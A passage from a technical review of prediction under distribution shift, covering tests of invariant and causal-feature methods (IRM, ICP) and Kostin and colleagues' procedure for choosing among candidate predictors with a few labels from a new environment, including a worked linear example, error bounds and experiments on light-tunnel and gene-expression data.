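A decisive benchmark would need environments whose differences researchers know or control. The best support for predicting from causes would come from a task with a complete list of the label's causes, where a predictor that uses only those causes is less accurate in training than one that also uses the label's effects, but more accurate after those effects change. If the causal predictor were still less accurate after a large change of this kind, with the label's own mechanism unchanged, that would be strong evidence against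 predicting from causes.

The most convincing evidence for matching invariances to the graph would be that the within-class penalty predicts better than IRM's constraint on anticausal tasks and worse on confounded-descendant tasks. Both methods would need equal tuning and access to the same recorded attributes. Kaur and colleagues' experiments on toy photographs come closest to this test, but the tabular benchmarks have too few anticausal features to repeat them.

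It would support bounded robustness if an intermediate penalty, chosen before anyone saw the new environment, beat both least squares and the causal predictor. The best penalty should also grow with the size of the shift. Finding a good intermediate value afterward would be much weaker evidence, because if many values are tried, one is likely to fit any given test set.

Supporters of adaptation need to show that a predictor updated with data from the new environment beats the best fixed one, and that the advantage grows as the hidden confounder shifts. XGBoost's lead on TableShift does not show this, because XGBoost received no data from the new environments. It used one fixed rule everywhere, though a flexible rule can learn different relations for different kinds of people.

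Methods that select causal features automatically need a further test. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used Nastl and Hardt's lists of causal features to check a rule-learning method on six TableShift datasets. As the models grew, the invariant version generally kept adding features from these lists, while the ordinary version could stop adding them. But the experiment used the original training and test populations as its two environments, so it had no third population for testing whether the selected features generalized better.

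### Using a few labels from the new environment

A hospital that can label some of its own patients can train several predictors on data from elsewhere and use its labels to choose among them, without settling whether invariant features predict better in general. Kostin and colleagues build the list of candidates from the available causal knowledge. For each causal graph and each set of changed mechanisms that a researcher can't rule out, they include the largest sets of features whose relation to the label would stay the same.

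If the researcher knows the graph and the changes, and there is no hidden confounding, this gives one set, which contains every feature except the symptoms whose mechanisms changed and anything downstream of them. With hidden confounders, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, even if the researcher knows the graph. A researcher who doesn't know the graph can use every set that passes the ICP test in the training environments, without taking their intersection.

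Their linear version of the skin-cancer example shows why a symptom can be worth keeping. The label Y is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and the symptoms X₃ and X₄ are each the label plus noise. All the noise terms have variance 1, as do X₁ and X₂. In the new population, the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each gain a constant t, while the equation for X₄ doesn't change. The average squared errors are:

| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
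|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Adding the unshifted symptom, X₄, to the causes halves the prediction error at every t, because X₄ contains information about the noise in the label that the causes lack. Using all four features gives an even lower error until t reaches about 1.22.

ICP would produce the first row if two training environments differed only in X₁. Every set containing X₁ would then pass the invariance test, and X₁ is the only variable those sets all share. ICP would correctly identify X₁ as a cause, but predicting from this incomplete set of causes fails badly when X₂ shifts. IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO would all produce the predictor in the last row, because nothing in these training environments shows that X₃ is unreliable.

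There must be enough labels to distinguish the candidates. As before, with M candidates and n labels, this requires a gap in error on the order of log(M)/n. The gap between using all four features and leaving out X₃ is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.06 at t = 1, so telling the two apart takes roughly 15 times as many labels at t = 1, though a wrong choice there also adds much less error.

Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the n labels is less efficient, because its guarantee has an error term on the order of √(log(M)/n). For 8 candidates and 100 labels, ignoring constants, that is 0.14, compared with 0.02 for log(M)/n. Kostin and colleagues get the smaller term with the following procedure:

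1. Train one predictor for each candidate set on the original data.
2. Fit a regression to half of the new labels, and discard any candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none remain, use that regression.
3. With the other half, compute a weighted average of the remaining candidates, discard those too far from the average, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

The second step prevents the old data from making predictions much worse than the new labels alone would allow. With d features, an ordinary regression needs on the order of d/ε new labels to get within ε of the lowest possible error. If one candidate is already within ε of that error and the others are clearly worse, the number of labels needed still grows with d but no longer depends on ε.

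A matching lower bound holds for two candidates and unlimited training data. If n is smaller than a constant divided by the gap Δ, for any algorithm there is a problem in which its excess error is at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability. So a rule that must choose one of the two candidates can choose the worse one. The proof doesn't show whether the log(M) factor is necessary for longer lists.

In simulations of the four-feature example with 4 labels and a medium shift, the procedure did worse than the predictor that used both causes and X₄, and longer candidate lists widened the gap. With 8 labels, it came much closer to that predictor. When the shift was large, the procedure had nearly the same error even with a list of every possible subset as it did with good causal knowledge.

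Kostin and colleagues also used measurements from a light tunnel, a physical device with a lamp, polarizing filters and sensors. Its causal graph is known, and the variables they left out acted as hidden confounders. They trained on three environments with 10,000 measurements each and tested under a new intervention that caused a strong shift. Pooled regression (ERM) had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then ICP, so a predictor chosen for invariance beat ERM on real measurements. The adaptive procedure had low error with few labels, and it began to outperform picking the best candidate as the number of labels grew.

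A second test used photographs from inside the tunnel to predict the lamp's brightness. The 21 candidates came from training ERM, IRM and GroupDRO on different combinations of three environments. With all three environments as training data, the methods produced very similar predictors, which had large errors in the new environment. As labels from the new environment accumulated, the adaptive procedure moved from the best candidate to a model trained on those labels. A procedure that picked the candidate with the lowest error did not make this move, and it sometimes did worse than using the new labels alone.

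The procedure in these experiments differs slightly from the one in the theorem. Kostin and colleagues set its two thresholds by estimating the noise from the new labels, which worked best in practice but doesn't guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

Causal knowledge was much less useful for gene-expression data. The team predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, with many unobserved genes acting as confounders. ICP rejected every subset of the nine, so the candidate list had to include all 512 subsets. Any improvement over the pooled model therefore comes from the new labels, not from knowledge of the causal graph.
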